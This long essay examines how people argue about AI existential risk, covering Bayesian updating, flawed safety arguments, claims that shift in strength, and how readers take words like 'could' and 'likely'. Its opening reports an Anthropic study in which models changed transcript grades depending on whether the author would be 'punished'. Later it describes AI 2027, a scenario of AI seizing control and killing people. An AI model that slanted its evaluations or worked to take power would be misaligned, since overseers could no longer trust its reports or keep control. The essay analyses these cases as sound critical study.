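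Other critics attack single steps. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never establish that a capable AI must want things, and then reports newer evidence against its own objection. Anthropic had models grade transcripts. When the models learned that a bad grade would lead to the author's "punishment", they gave good grades about 74% of the time. When good grades would lead to punishment, the figure fell to 3%. The models' grades clearly depended on the consequences, which is some evidence that they have preferences. It is not evidence of the wrong preferences, since reluctance to see someone punished may be just what Anthropic was aiming for. Transformer's *Book Review* objects to the second step that humans far outclass monkeys and yet keep them around. (They have also put more than half of all primate species in danger of extinction, so the example is not very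 reassuring.)

*Mechanize Work's Essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* discusses the complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could refute. If the danger appears only once a system is strong enough to kill everyone, nobody can test for it directly beforehand. Such a claim may still be true, but nobody can become certain of it by testing it.

Yudkowsky has also been sure of a forecast that failed. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls his claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", and adds that a person can be overconfident and still be right. The failed forecast is a reason not to take Yudkowsky's confidence as evidence, but it does not weaken the three steps.

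*The title is reasonable* defends the unqualified wording of Yudkowsky and Soares's book title. Its author is less confident than they are but thinks the book's title is probably true, and wants critics to say which step of the argument they reject instead of complaining about the tone. In a comment on the post, Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, calls Yudkowsky and Soares unreasonably overconfident but doesn't consider this a serious fault.

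Yudkowsky dislikes stating a P(doom). In *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* he objects that the number should depend on what people do, and that two people with the same number may have very different pictures of the world. So the book's certainty is best read as moral certainty, meaning that he and Soares are sure enough to demand a worldwide halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes a similar demand with less certainty, proposing a treaty and citing, among other things, Yoshua Bengio's 20% estimate of catastrophe.

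### Certainty among the sceptics

In March 2025 LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Big Technology podcast that there was absolutely no way to reach human-level AI just by scaling up language models. His usual reasons are that these models understand the physical world poorly, lack lasting memory and can't really plan. These may be serious weaknesses, but to be certain he would have to show that no larger model could overcome them, and nobody has proved that.

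LeCun's claim is also narrower than it sounds, because it is only about scaling up language models. Developers now also train them by trial and error on hard problems and connect them to other software. If such a system reached human level, LeCun could say that scaling alone hadn't done it. He expects human-level AI to come by another route, so he could be right about language models while Yudkowsky and Soares are right about what happens if anyone builds superintelligence.

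He speaks with the same certainty about how superintelligence will arrive. Koçak and colleagues report that he called the idea of a single sudden event false. A gradual arrival may well be more likely, but nothing we know rules out a sudden one.

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) appeals to the record instead. He writes that sixty years after the mathematician I. J. Good speculated about machines that design better machines, nobody has observed sustained self-improvement of that kind, or misalignment that is both lethal and intractable. His evidence ends in November 2025, and AI companies have since given their systems a growing share of the work of building the next ones. But even the evidence up to that date supports his argument less than he suggests.

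### Why evidence can't move a probability of 0 or 1

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a piece of evidence E on the probability of a hypothesis H:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

Let H be the claim that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, and E the fact that no AI had shown lethal misalignment by November 2025. H is about machines more capable than any that existed then, so E is nearly as likely if H is true as if it is false. Someone who starts at 20%, and thinks E has a 95% chance if H is true and a 100% chance if it is false, should move to 0.19/0.99, or about 19%. (The absence of self-improving machines counts for more against the claim that superintelligence is near.)

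If P(H) is 0, the numerator in Bayes' theorem is 0, so the probability of H given E is 0 whatever E is. If P(H) is 1, P(not H) is 0, which makes the numerator and denominator equal, so the result is always 1. Two independent observations, each a thousand times more likely if H is true than if it is false, would bring someone who initially gave H one chance in a million to about 50%, but would leave someone who started at 0 unmoved.

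Yudkowsky prefers to express probabilities as log-odds, the logarithm of P(H)/P(not H). On this scale, each piece of evidence adds or subtracts an amount, and probabilities of 0 and 1 lie at minus and plus infinity.

Evidence can't easily take anyone to probability 1 either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, evidence can make a claim certain only if the evidence is itself certain, and that certainty needs a source too. The philosopher Timothy Williamson gives probability 1 to whatever a person knows, but he also holds that new evidence can destroy knowledge. On his account, a claim can therefore lose its probability of 1, which Bayes' rule alone doesn't allow.

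People who call a technology impossible sometimes change their minds when they see it working, so they must have meant something weaker than a probability of 0.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

A very confident forecast can fail because of a simple mistake. *Predicting the Future (of Life)* (Aguirre, 2016) used eclipses as an example of what we can know in advance, but gave the date of the next total eclipse over the United States as 14 August 2017. The eclipse took place on 21 August, as astronomers had calculated.

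Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this. Let X be a catastrophe and A the claim that the argument about it is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report that concludes "one in a billion" has estimated only P(X | A). Suppose the argument has one chance in a thousand of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe still has only one chance in a thousand. Then

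P(X) ≈ 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

which is one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw.

One in a thousand is a modest estimate of how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers which estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. Although lives depend on it, hospital staff get the dose wrong in roughly 1 to 2% of cases.

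Arguments can also fail because their theory or model is wrong. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was incomplete because no one yet knew about radioactivity. In 1954 American weapon designers expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. If an argument's theory, model and arithmetic each have a 99.9% chance of being right, given that the parts before them are right, there is still about a 0.3% chance that at least one is wrong.

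The formula also lowers very high probabilities. Suppose Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, if sound, makes extinction 99% likely once someone builds superintelligence. A reader who is 80% sure the argument is sound, and would put the risk at 20% if it is not, should estimate the risk at 83%. A sceptic who is 90% sure of an argument that such a disaster is impossible, and would also put the risk at 20% if that argument is unsound, should estimate it at 2%.

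Ord and colleagues applied the formula to particle colliders. A safety analysis for an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State, put the risk from strangelets below two in a billion per year. Strangelets are hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. But the analysis took about 30 steps, and if each had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far higher than the estimated risk.

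The safety case had a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth's having survived billions of years of cosmic rays, but observers will find themselves on a surviving planet however rare such planets are, so our own survival is weak evidence of safety. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. They corrected for the flaw and got a risk below one in a trillion per year, so the collider still appeared safe.

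The main study of black hole risk at the Large Hadron Collider gave no probability and concluded that there was no risk of any significance. One of its two authors, Michelangelo Mangano, later spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Suppose the study had only one chance in 10,000 of a serious flaw, and that even with a flaw the Earth had only one chance in a million of being destroyed. The risk would be 10⁻¹⁰, or 10³⁰ times Mangano's figure. A number like 10⁻⁴⁰ can only be the probability of disaster assuming the physics is right, not anyone's overall probability.

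Ord and colleagues then asked how low the risk had to be to be acceptable. If people would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of disaster had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million, given a population of 6.5 billion. If the chance of a flaw was one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody should assume a figure that low without an argument for it.

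This is the weakest part of their case, because that last probability is almost entirely a guess. Many flawed arguments have true conclusions, as the New York collider's did, and someone who puts the probability at one in a million instead of 0.15% will find the risk easily tolerable. The study also gave three arguments for safety: black holes should evaporate; if they didn't, they should keep an electric charge that would make cosmic rays a fair test; and if they did neither, dense stars that have survived cosmic rays show that any black holes would grow too slowly to matter. If each argument had an independent 1% chance of failing, all three would fail one time in a million. The real figure is higher because they share some physics, but backup arguments like these improve safety more than making one of them more precise.

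Tiny probabilities can still be justified. Ord and colleagues cite Yudkowsky's remark that without them nobody could run a lottery. A lottery's odds come from counting equally likely tickets, and they are right as long as the draw is fair. The odds of winning the American Hot Lotto jackpot were about one in 11 million, but they did not apply to the winning ticket of December 2010, because Eddie Tipton, who worked for the association that ran the draw, had tampered with the random number generator.

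## How an argument changes strength between premise and conclusion

In *If and Then*, Nordmann illustrates the leap from a merely possible technology to an urgent problem with an American government booklet from 1999. The booklet asks readers to consider the claim that nanobiology will help people live longer. The next sentence says longer lives "will mean more people on Earth", and the third asks how many more the Earth can sustain. By then the booklet is treating the claim as fact, without having given any reason to believe it.

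A shift of level is a change in the strength of a claim from one step of an argument to the next, with no reason given.

### Nordmann on immortality

Nordmann's clearest example is about ageing:

1. If people ever learn to stop ageing, they will face the question of whether withholding the treatment is tantamount to murder.
2. Research might make this possible one day.
3. So anyone who doubts that research can bring about immortality in time to matter is complicit in murder.

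Nordmann accepts the first step as legitimate. By the third step, the "if" is gone, and the question of whether withholding a treatment is murder has become a claim that it is. The accused has only doubted a research programme. She can't have withheld a treatment, because none exists yet. Repairing the argument would require evidence that the research will probably succeed in time to save people now alive and that doubters are slowing it down, as well as a moral argument that slowing it down is as bad as killing.

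Perhaps nobody has argued exactly this way. Nordmann quotes Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research on ageing, as seeing no difference between preventing a death through medicine and by defeating ageing. But that is a claim about the value of a cure, and Nordmann doesn't attribute the accusation of murder to de Grey or anyone else.

Nordmann has three complaints about arguments like this. They rely on credulity and sleight of hand, so we shouldn't take their foresight seriously. They waste ethical concern, which is scarce, on incredible futures when present developments need it. And they raise unintelligible questions, because we can't imagine ourselves as something other than what we are. Anyone can wish to play the piano like Glenn Gould, but nobody is in a position to judge whether humanity would be better off with more people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King. (Nordmann wonders whether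 a crowd of them would start fighting.)

Nordmann's best illustration of credulity comes from the draft minutes of a workshop on machines that read signals from the brain. Paralysed patients could communicate at 2 bits a minute in 2002 and at 40 bits, or about five letters, four years later. The minutes added that, at a similar rate of progress, patients might communicate about as fast as natural speech by 2020. "A similar rate" could mean adding 9.5 bits a minute each year, which would give 173 bits, or about 22 letters, a minute by 2020. It could also mean multiplying the speed by 20 every four years, which would give about 1.4 million bits a minute, more than 200 times as fast as people talk. Two measurements aren't enough to show which to expect. In 2023 two American teams reported implants that turned attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, roughly half the speed of conversation.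 The forecast was therefore closer than Nordmann might have expected, but it was still a poor inference from two numbers.

The longest-lasting complaint is about wasted attention. Hansson argues in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic* that unrealistic scenarios can do harm in applied ethics if they divert attention from more urgent issues. Critics have since made the same complaint about AI, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics*. They also object that studying only the worst outcomes gives no guidance for the more likely futures in which society avoids those outcomes but still changes irreversibly.

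The complaint that such questions are unintelligible has little force outside debates about redesigning people. We don't have to imagine ourselves as a different kind of creature to ask whether anyone could switch off a superintelligence.

Nordmann doesn't object to invented cases as such. Descartes imagined a demon that deceives us about everything we perceive, and philosophers have learned from the example without believing in the demon. He also doesn't object to acting on climate forecasts, because people first satisfied themselves that the warming trend was real or at least highly plausible.

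### Roache's reply

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that ethicists should concentrate on maximising what is most valuable, whether or not an issue is current or likely to arise, rather than worry about speculation. She thinks avoiding speculative scenarios would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance. She also points out that cost-benefit analysis can justify preparing for a very unlikely outcome if it would be bad enough.

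Roache explicitly sets aside the complaint that speculation makes futures look more probable than they are, because she doesn't think it is a compelling case against speculation by itself. This is reasonable, since people can speculate and still be honest about the odds. But cost-benefit analysis uses those odds. Suppose a disaster would cost £10 billion, and an official raises her estimate of its probability from 1% to 10% after reading several vivid papers that contain no new evidence. Her estimate of the expected loss rises from £100 million to £1 billion, and she may take money from something that matters more. So anyone who accepts Roache's view has the same reason as Nordmann to object when an argument starts from what might happen and concludes that it will.

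An opinion piece from the Oxford Martin School proposes a compromise in which the more someone has to speculate about a technology's features, the more she should confine herself to theory and avoid practical recommendations. This would rule out the third step about immortality but not the first.

People can use a scenario to examine the assumptions behind a promised future, or to argue about whether that future is plausible or desirable, without claiming that it will happen. Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation*, distinguishes these exercises from treating anticipation as knowledge of what is coming. He agrees with Nordmann that treating it as such knowledge can make one future look fixed.

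### Shifts that strengthen a forecast

Nordmann's basic case is an argument that drops the "if", moving from "if A happens, B follows" to "B is coming". The futurologist Ian Pearson and others have proposed that if machines act more and more on their own, we need to change criminal law to hold them responsible. The need for new laws then appears to exist already, even though the machines are hypothetical. The missing premise is that such machines will probably arrive before lawmakers could respond to them. Without it, the conditional claim supports very little, as Floridi pointed out in his remark about the Four Horsemen.

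Another common shift is from "A cannot be ruled out" or "A could happen" to "A is likely". Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, summarise a standard argument about superintelligence that makes this shift. If people create an AI with superhuman capacities, it could use them to pursue any goal, and some goals might require destroying humanity. So superintelligent AI "can easily result in an Armageddon". The premises establish only that dangerous goals exist. The word "easily" needs a further premise, that an AI is fairly likely to end up with one of them.

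Nordmann accuses the philosopher Nick Bostrom of making a similar mistake by inferring equal probability from a lack of certainty. Bostrom had written that assuming AI was impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. He added that anyone who described the world of 2050 without human-level AI was making a big assumption that "could well turn out to be false", and concluded that it was important to consider the alternative.

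Inferring equal probability would be a mistake, since nobody can be certain that a particular house won't burn down tonight, yet the chance is tiny. But Bostrom concludes only that the possibility deserves consideration. Nordmann then restates the inference "in other words", saying that if we can't be sure something is impossible, that is sufficient reason to take it seriously. This summary is fairer, but it describes a much weaker inference than the one he accused Bostrom of making, so Nordmann's own account of the argument changes strength between two sentences.

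People also often go straight from "cannot be ruled out" to a duty to act. A commenter on *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, by the philosopher Richard Chappell (2025), argues that we can't rule out living at the "hinge of history", a time with unusual influence over the future, and that the stakes would be so high that we ought to act significantly on that basis. But nobody can rule out Katzav's six-year-old hacker either, so being unable to rule something out isn't enough reason to act on it. Chappell supplies a premise that would help, that the possibility has a real probability, such as 1%, but someone then has to defend that figure.

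"No barrier in principle" becomes "a matter of time" when someone assumes that people will eventually do whatever nature allows. In 1956 Frank Lloyd Wright presented a design for a mile-high skyscraper. No law of nature forbids building one, but nobody has. The inference works only if we also assume that people will keep trying and that no practical obstacle will stop them for good. For superintelligence, the first assumption looks safe for now, because companies are spending enormous sums on AI.

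Someone can also conclude that a whole story is plausible because each of its steps is. The usual objection is that the probabilities of the steps multiply, but the reason for believing one step may also undermine another. In Dung's argument about human disempowerment, companies build powerful AI because they can't agree to hold back, and some of it pursues goals that they didn't intend. Each step is plausible by itself. But if the systems plainly ignored their developers, fewer companies would want to sell them and an agreement would be easier to reach. Carlsmith deals with this by specifying that the dangerous systems still look attractive to deploy. In general, the argument needs a single account in which each step remains credible if the earlier ones are true.

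### Saying one thing and defending another

In a "motte and bailey" argument, someone asserts a bold claim, defends a modest one when challenged, and then goes back to the bold one. For example, "reality is socially constructed" can mean only that we see the world through our culture's categories, so that one person calls a bluish-green shade blue and another calls it green. It can also mean that there are no facts apart from what a society believes, which is a much bolder claim. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel introduced the "motte and bailey doctrine" in 2005 to criticise postmodernist writers, and Slate Star Codex's *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014) helped to popularise it. The name comes from medieval castles, where people lived and worked in the bailey, an enclosed yard, and retreated to the motte, a mound with a tower on it, when enemies came.

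In the AI debate, the bold claim might be "superintelligence will kill everyone" and the modest one "you can't be sure that it won't". The two claims support different policies. A reader told AI Impacts that a credible but unlikely threat may be worth working hard on, whereas a near certainty may call for drastic measures soon. Someone who argues for drastic measures from the bold claim can't defend them by showing only that the modest one is true. She also needs reasons to think that survival is very unlikely.

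Sceptics too can switch between a bold claim, such as "worrying about superintelligence is laughable", and a modest one, such as "today's chatbots don't really think". A defender of Floridi who retreats to the modest claim whenever machines improve, and then returns to the bold one, is using this tactic.

### Shifts that weaken a forecast

Sceptics often conclude that A is improbable because nobody has proved it. Nordmann describes the first half of an if-and-then sentence as "an improbable, merely possible future", as though the two adjectives meant the same. He gives reasons for doubting that machines will read thoughts, but when he calls Bostrom's intelligent machines "something that remains incredible", he relies mainly on the weakness of Bostrom's argument. A weak argument for A barely changes the probability of A, which may already be high or low.

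The missing premise is that we would expect to have proof by now if A were true. This premise often holds. For example, if a bridge had a serious crack, inspectors who looked closely would probably have found it. The premise is harder to defend for a machine that nobody has built, because much of the best evidence would come only from building the machine.

Arguments often then move from "A is improbable" to "we can ignore A". Chappell accuses another philosopher, David Thorstad, of giving the impression that the second follows from the first. Thorstad criticises longtermism, the view that influencing the distant future is a very important moral aim. Part of the case for longtermism is that the risk of extinction is high now but could become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries, perhaps because superintelligent AI makes the world much safer. Thorstad thinks this is improbable.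 Chappell replies that the question is whether the probability is negligible, and he compares the situation to the risk of a house fire, which most people don't expect but still insure against.

To repair the inference, the sceptic has to say how small the probability is, how bad the outcome would be, and why the product of the two is too small to matter. A commenter on *The basic argument for AI safety*, another of Chappell's forum posts, comes close to this. He guesses that the chance of human extinction within ten years is one in ten million, and concludes that there should be some research and precaution but nothing urgent. With about 8 billion people alive, that means 800 expected deaths over ten years, leaving aside future generations. His guess may be far too low, but critics know which number to dispute because he states it instead of just saying "unlikely".

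People also go from calling a claim speculative to calling it false. In *Why I No Longer Find Rationalist AI Safety Arguments*, a forum writer recounts how the physicist David Deutsch's work convinced him that the standard account of AI risk is "mistaken at a deep level". One of his objections is to the account's philosophy of prediction. If nobody can predict how future AI will behave, nobody has shown that it will be dangerous or that it will be safe. To call the forecast of danger false, he needs a reason to expect the opposite outcome. His other objections, about knowledge and personhood, might supply one. For example, he could argue that any machine creative enough to take over would be a person who could be persuaded not to.

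### The basic argument, line by line

*The basic argument for AI safety* is a good test case because it is short and Chappell defended it in replies in January 2026. The table splits his premises into separate claims.

| Line | Level |
|---|---|
| 1. It is only a matter of time until people develop superintelligence. | Certain, with no date |
| 2. No barrier in principle prevents it, and we shouldn't expect society to block it by default. | Possible |
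| 3. We can't be confident that it is more than ten years away. | Possible within ten years |
| 4. There is at least a 1% chance of it within five years. | Probable to a stated degree |
| 5. We can't be confident that humanity would survive it for long. | Possible, if superintelligence arrives |
| 6. Even without sudden jumps in AI, gradual disempowerment is a highly credible concern. | Plausible |
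| 7. A 1% chance, within ten years, of technology that we can't be confident of surviving is a credible near-term risk, and we shouldn't neglect such risks. | A rule for action |
| 8. So AI risk warrants urgent research and precautions. | A conclusion about what to do |

The largest shift is between lines 2 and 1, where the lack of a barrier in principle supports the claim that superintelligence is only a matter of time. Chappell doesn't seem to hold line 1 very firmly himself, since he allows that superintelligence may be unachievable. In the discussion he says he would think this more likely if nobody had developed it within a century of the first impressive progress.

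But line 8 doesn't depend on line 1. Someone who thinks people will probably never build superintelligence can still give it a 1% chance within five years. Line 8 doesn't depend on line 3 either. Most people would call her confident if she were 95% sure that superintelligence was more than ten years away, but that would still leave a 5% chance that it arrives sooner.

The argument therefore depends mostly on line 4, which the post supports only by appealing to reasonable uncertainty. In the replies, Chappell adds that superintelligence is more likely than usual in a decade when AI has made extraordinary progress and a fair number of experts take the prospect seriously. He asks the critic to imagine a list, made at the end of history, of the 100 greatest periods of breakthrough in computer science before superintelligence, and says it would be incredible to deny that the present belongs on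 it.

If superintelligence is certain to arrive in one of those periods, and all of them are equally likely, the chance for the present period is 1%. If there is only an even chance that it ever arrives, the figure falls to 0.5%, so weakening line 1 this way only halves the estimate. A critic can weaken the argument more by questioning why the periods should be equally likely.

Two more changes occur between lines 5 and 7. "Credible" in line 6 means that there is a believable account of how people could lose power, while in line 7 it covers any danger that passes a numerical test. And the 1% in line 7 is the chance of superintelligence within ten years, so the chance of disaster is lower. If "can't be confident" in line 5 means a 10% chance that humanity doesn't survive, the chance that superintelligence arrives in that time and human extinction follows is 0.1%, not the 1% that a reader might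 think Chappell has argued for.

The argument would be clearer without its first three lines, even to sceptics who reject one of its claims. Its claims would then be that there is at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years, that if it arrives there is at least a 10% chance of humanity being destroyed or disempowered, and that a 0.1% chance of this outcome is enough to justify urgent research and precautions.

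### The lead reply

The critic who wrote the lead reply says he is an AI researcher. His argument about the date starts from a prior far below 1% for any single decade. He then calls it "clear" that present language models are not sufficient for AGI, because they can't assess their own abilities and efficiently learn the ones they lack. He concludes that present progress isn't moving towards AGI and isn't good evidence that AGI is near.

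Given his prior, "it is improbable" does follow from "there is little evidence", but the prior is very low. If superintelligence is certain to arrive eventually and is equally likely to arrive in each decade, a 1% chance per decade means that its possible arrival dates span a thousand years, and a 0.1% chance means that they span ten thousand. Another commenter gives it a 25% chance of arriving within a century, an average of 2.5% per decade, and says that he would still worry if the chance for the next decade were only a fifth of that average.

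The claim becomes stronger between the second and third steps, from "not sufficient" to "no progress towards". Petrol engines were not sufficient for flight, but better engines helped the Wright brothers build an aeroplane. The critic needs the further premise that AGI depends on something unrelated to present work. He supplies it later, writing that "something else entirely is required", but only as his own estimate. He also writes that nobody knows what breakthroughs superintelligence needs. If so, he can't be very sure that present systems contribute nothing to them.

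He then argues that work on AI safety fails on two other counts: many people already do it, and nobody can research a technology that doesn't exist. The second argument is incomplete, because engineers routinely study the safety of bridges before anyone builds them. He also needs the premise that we can learn nothing about controlling AI's successors from experiments on existing AI. He has some reason to believe this, since he thinks the successors will use entirely different technology, but that prediction is the same uncertain estimate he relied on earlier.

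Like Chappell, the critic doesn't need his strongest premise. He says that even if AGI had a 1% chance of arriving in the next decade, AI safety would still be a poor choice for people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to do good. That conclusion is compatible with Chappell's, because society might have good reason to investigate a danger even if enough people were already working on it and the next donation would do more good elsewhere.

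### When the accusation is wrong

An argument that seems to change strength between premise and conclusion may be a reasonable inference with an unstated premise. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Fallacy Fallacy* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry explains why he came to doubt the usefulness of the standard list of logical fallacies he used to teach. In a reply to a reader at Persuasion, which published his essay, he argues that many supposed fallacies are ordinary defeasible inferences, which are reasonable unless something in the situation defeats them. A doctor who says "we can't rule out meningitis, so start antibiotics" is reasoning well, because meningitis can kill within a day and the drugs are fairly safe. "We can't rule out a meteorite, so move the car" has the same form but is unreasonable.

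The abstract of Dung's *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* contains a similar case. Aligning AI with its designers' goals appears to be hard, and many actors might build powerful AI, so misaligned powerful AI "will be built". The number of actors may justify some of this shift from "might" to "will", and it is the best part of the argument. If 20 developers each have an independent 10% chance of producing a dangerously misaligned system, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. With five developers, it is 41%. The real chances are not independent, because developers copy each other's methods and may all succeed or fail together.

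Sometimes the stronger and weaker claims come from different people. Yampolskiy says that permanent control of superintelligence is effectively impossible. Yudkowsky says in *AGI Ruin* that nothing in his argument is about impossibility in principle, and that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Neither man has changed his claim, though someone who hears both might think the worried side has retreated from impossibility to difficulty. Likewise, it isn't in itself a motte and bailey for Bensinger to defend a 10% risk while Yudkowsky and Soares assert near certainty. It would become one if Bensinger treated his defence of 10% as support for near certainty.

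Writers may also leave out hedges for style and say so. The computer scientist Boaz Barak begins *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* by warning that everything in it is significantly uncertain, and that he has stated his points in their strongest form to make them easier to read. Quoting one of those points next to a more cautious remark of his therefore does not show that his claim changed strength.

Summaries can also mislead readers about an argument. Thorstad accused Chappell of relying mainly on probabilities that he had assigned without substantial new evidence. Chappell replied that his post, *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, was meant to warn people against relying on a single model of the future when other models might be right, and didn't argue for any particular probability. But he conceded that his rough, throwaway description of the post in a comment had distracted readers from his point.

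## How readers and reporters understand "could", "plausible" and "likely"

Readers can take a claim to be stronger or weaker than its writer meant. In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates reported that an attack on Yugoslavia that year by the Soviet Union's satellite states was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to run the office, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This alarmed the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the estimate with him what odds they had meant, and their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

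People agree more on the meaning of some words than others. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, reported a survey that found general agreement on "probable" and its equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions. Andrew and Michael Mauboussin, whose account of Kent's problem Collins (2018) quotes in *How likely is “likely”?*, later polled about 1,700 people online. Most of them put a "real possibility" between 20% and 80%, the same range as Kent's colleagues. "Possible" and related words were among those whose interpretations varied most.

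### How the public reads "likely"

In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues gave 223 volunteers from the public sentences containing probability words from the IPCC's 2007 report, and asked what probability each sentence conveyed. The IPCC had defined "very likely" as more than 90% and "very unlikely" as less than 10%. The volunteers' answers were too close to 50% for both high and low probabilities, and letting them consult the IPCC's table of definitions made little difference.

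In 2014 Budescu's group published a larger version, in which more than 10,000 people in 24 countries read eight such sentences in 17 languages. People typically took "very likely" to mean about 70%. If readers treat statements about AI the same way, someone who calls extinction "very unlikely", meaning 2%, will frighten them more than intended, and someone who calls large job losses "very likely", meaning 95%, will worry them less than intended.

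Adam Harris and Adam Corner found in 2011 that people give a higher number to the same expression when it describes a severe outcome. Extinction is among the most severe outcomes, so this effect would add to the first mistake. In an American sample, Budescu's group also found that people's readings of the panel's words varied with their views on climate change. A worried reader and a sceptical one may therefore infer different probabilities from the same sentence about AI, each closer to what that reader already thought.

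### What people say can happen

In most experiments on probability words, researchers ask people for a number. In *Verbal Probabilities*, Teigen, Juanchich and Filkukova instead described a sample of laptop batteries that lasted from 1.5 to 3.5 hours and asked which durations were "certain" and which were "possible". People chose low values for "certain" and high or maximum values for "possible", although few batteries lasted that long.

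These choices make sense, because every battery in the sample lasted at least 1.5 hours and the best lasted 3.5. It is safe to say that a battery will last 1.5 hours, and possible that it will last 3.5. Juanchich et al. report a stranger result for "unlikely". People usually equate the word with a probability of 10 to 40%, but when asked to name an unlikely outcome, they often chose a duration longer than any battery in the sample had lasted.

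Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, studied how speakers use "can" and how listeners interpret it. Speakers used it for extreme outcomes, but listeners believed that those outcomes were fairly probable. If a shop assistant truthfully says that a laptop can run for 3.5 hours, a customer who understands every word may still expect something close to that, because she doesn't know that the assistant picked the top of the range.

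In five experiments, Filkukova and Teigen asked people how common the effects of products such as cosmetics and drugs were. *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits* reports that people thought side effects that "can" happen were more frequent than the intended benefits.

"AI could cause human extinction" also describes the extreme of a range of outcomes. A speaker may mention extinction because it is the worst outcome she can't rule out, while her listener thinks she means it has a substantial chance of happening. The comparison is imperfect because the battery buyer could look up the distribution, and nobody has one for AI. The listener is probably worse off than the buyer, because she has nothing to correct her impression with.

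Fewer experiments deal with "plausible". Louise Connell and Mark Keane (2004) asked people to rate the plausibility of short descriptions of two events, and people gave the highest ratings when the first event would cause the second. This fits the experiment by Derbyshire and colleagues, in which people's ratings distinguished causal coherence from likelihood. A reader who calls an AI scenario plausible may mean only that its events follow from one another, so a reporter shouldn't paraphrase the word as "likely".

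### When a longer story seems more probable

In July 1982, at a conference in Istanbul, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters about possible events in 1983. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and that suspension. The second event can't be more probable, because it includes the first. But the forecasters' average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, and 0.14% for the suspension alone.

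This is the conjunction effect. The invasion supplied a reason for the break in relations, which made the break easier to imagine. No forecaster contradicted himself, since each saw only one version. Readers of the news also usually see only one version, the one with the invasion, and never have to estimate how likely the break is on its own.

Tversky and Kahneman published the result in 1983, alongside their better-known question about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. Of 142 students, 85% thought it more probable that she was a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

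Later researchers reproduced the Linda result many times, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how they run the experiment. When Gary Charness and colleagues (2010) paid students for a correct answer, about a third got it wrong. When paid students could also discuss the problem in groups of three, only about a tenth did. Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer (1999) asked how many of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers, and how many were feminist bank tellers, and most of the errors disappeared. Kahneman disputed how generally this rewording worked. He and Hertwig then ran experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and some errors remained despite the new wording.

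Detail can also make an event seem less probable. Steven Sloman and colleagues (2004) found that people gave a lower probability to a broad category, such as death from disease, when the question listed atypical examples of it. Details can therefore make a scenario seem more or less probable, depending on how typical the reader finds them.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo published with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean in April 2025, is a month-by-month story of this sort. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI systems to speed up its own research. China steals one of its models early in 2027, so neither side wants to slow down, and superintelligence arrives by the end of the year. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the machines kill nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030, and in the other, OpenBrain slows down and people keep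 control.

The five did not claim that this would happen. Alexander wrote in a blog post introducing the scenario that Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were working on it, and that the others had later medians. He suggested reading it as "an 80th percentile fast scenario". In November 2025 the group added a note to the website saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can come before the median because 2027 could have, for example, a 15% chance, more than any other year, while most of the probability falls in later years.

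On Alexander's reading, there was roughly a 20% chance that progress would be at least as fast as in the story. The story itself has to be much less likely. Suppose it adds only five details to that rough outline, and each has an even chance given the ones before:

0.2 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.006

That is 0.6%, and the real story has far more than five details.

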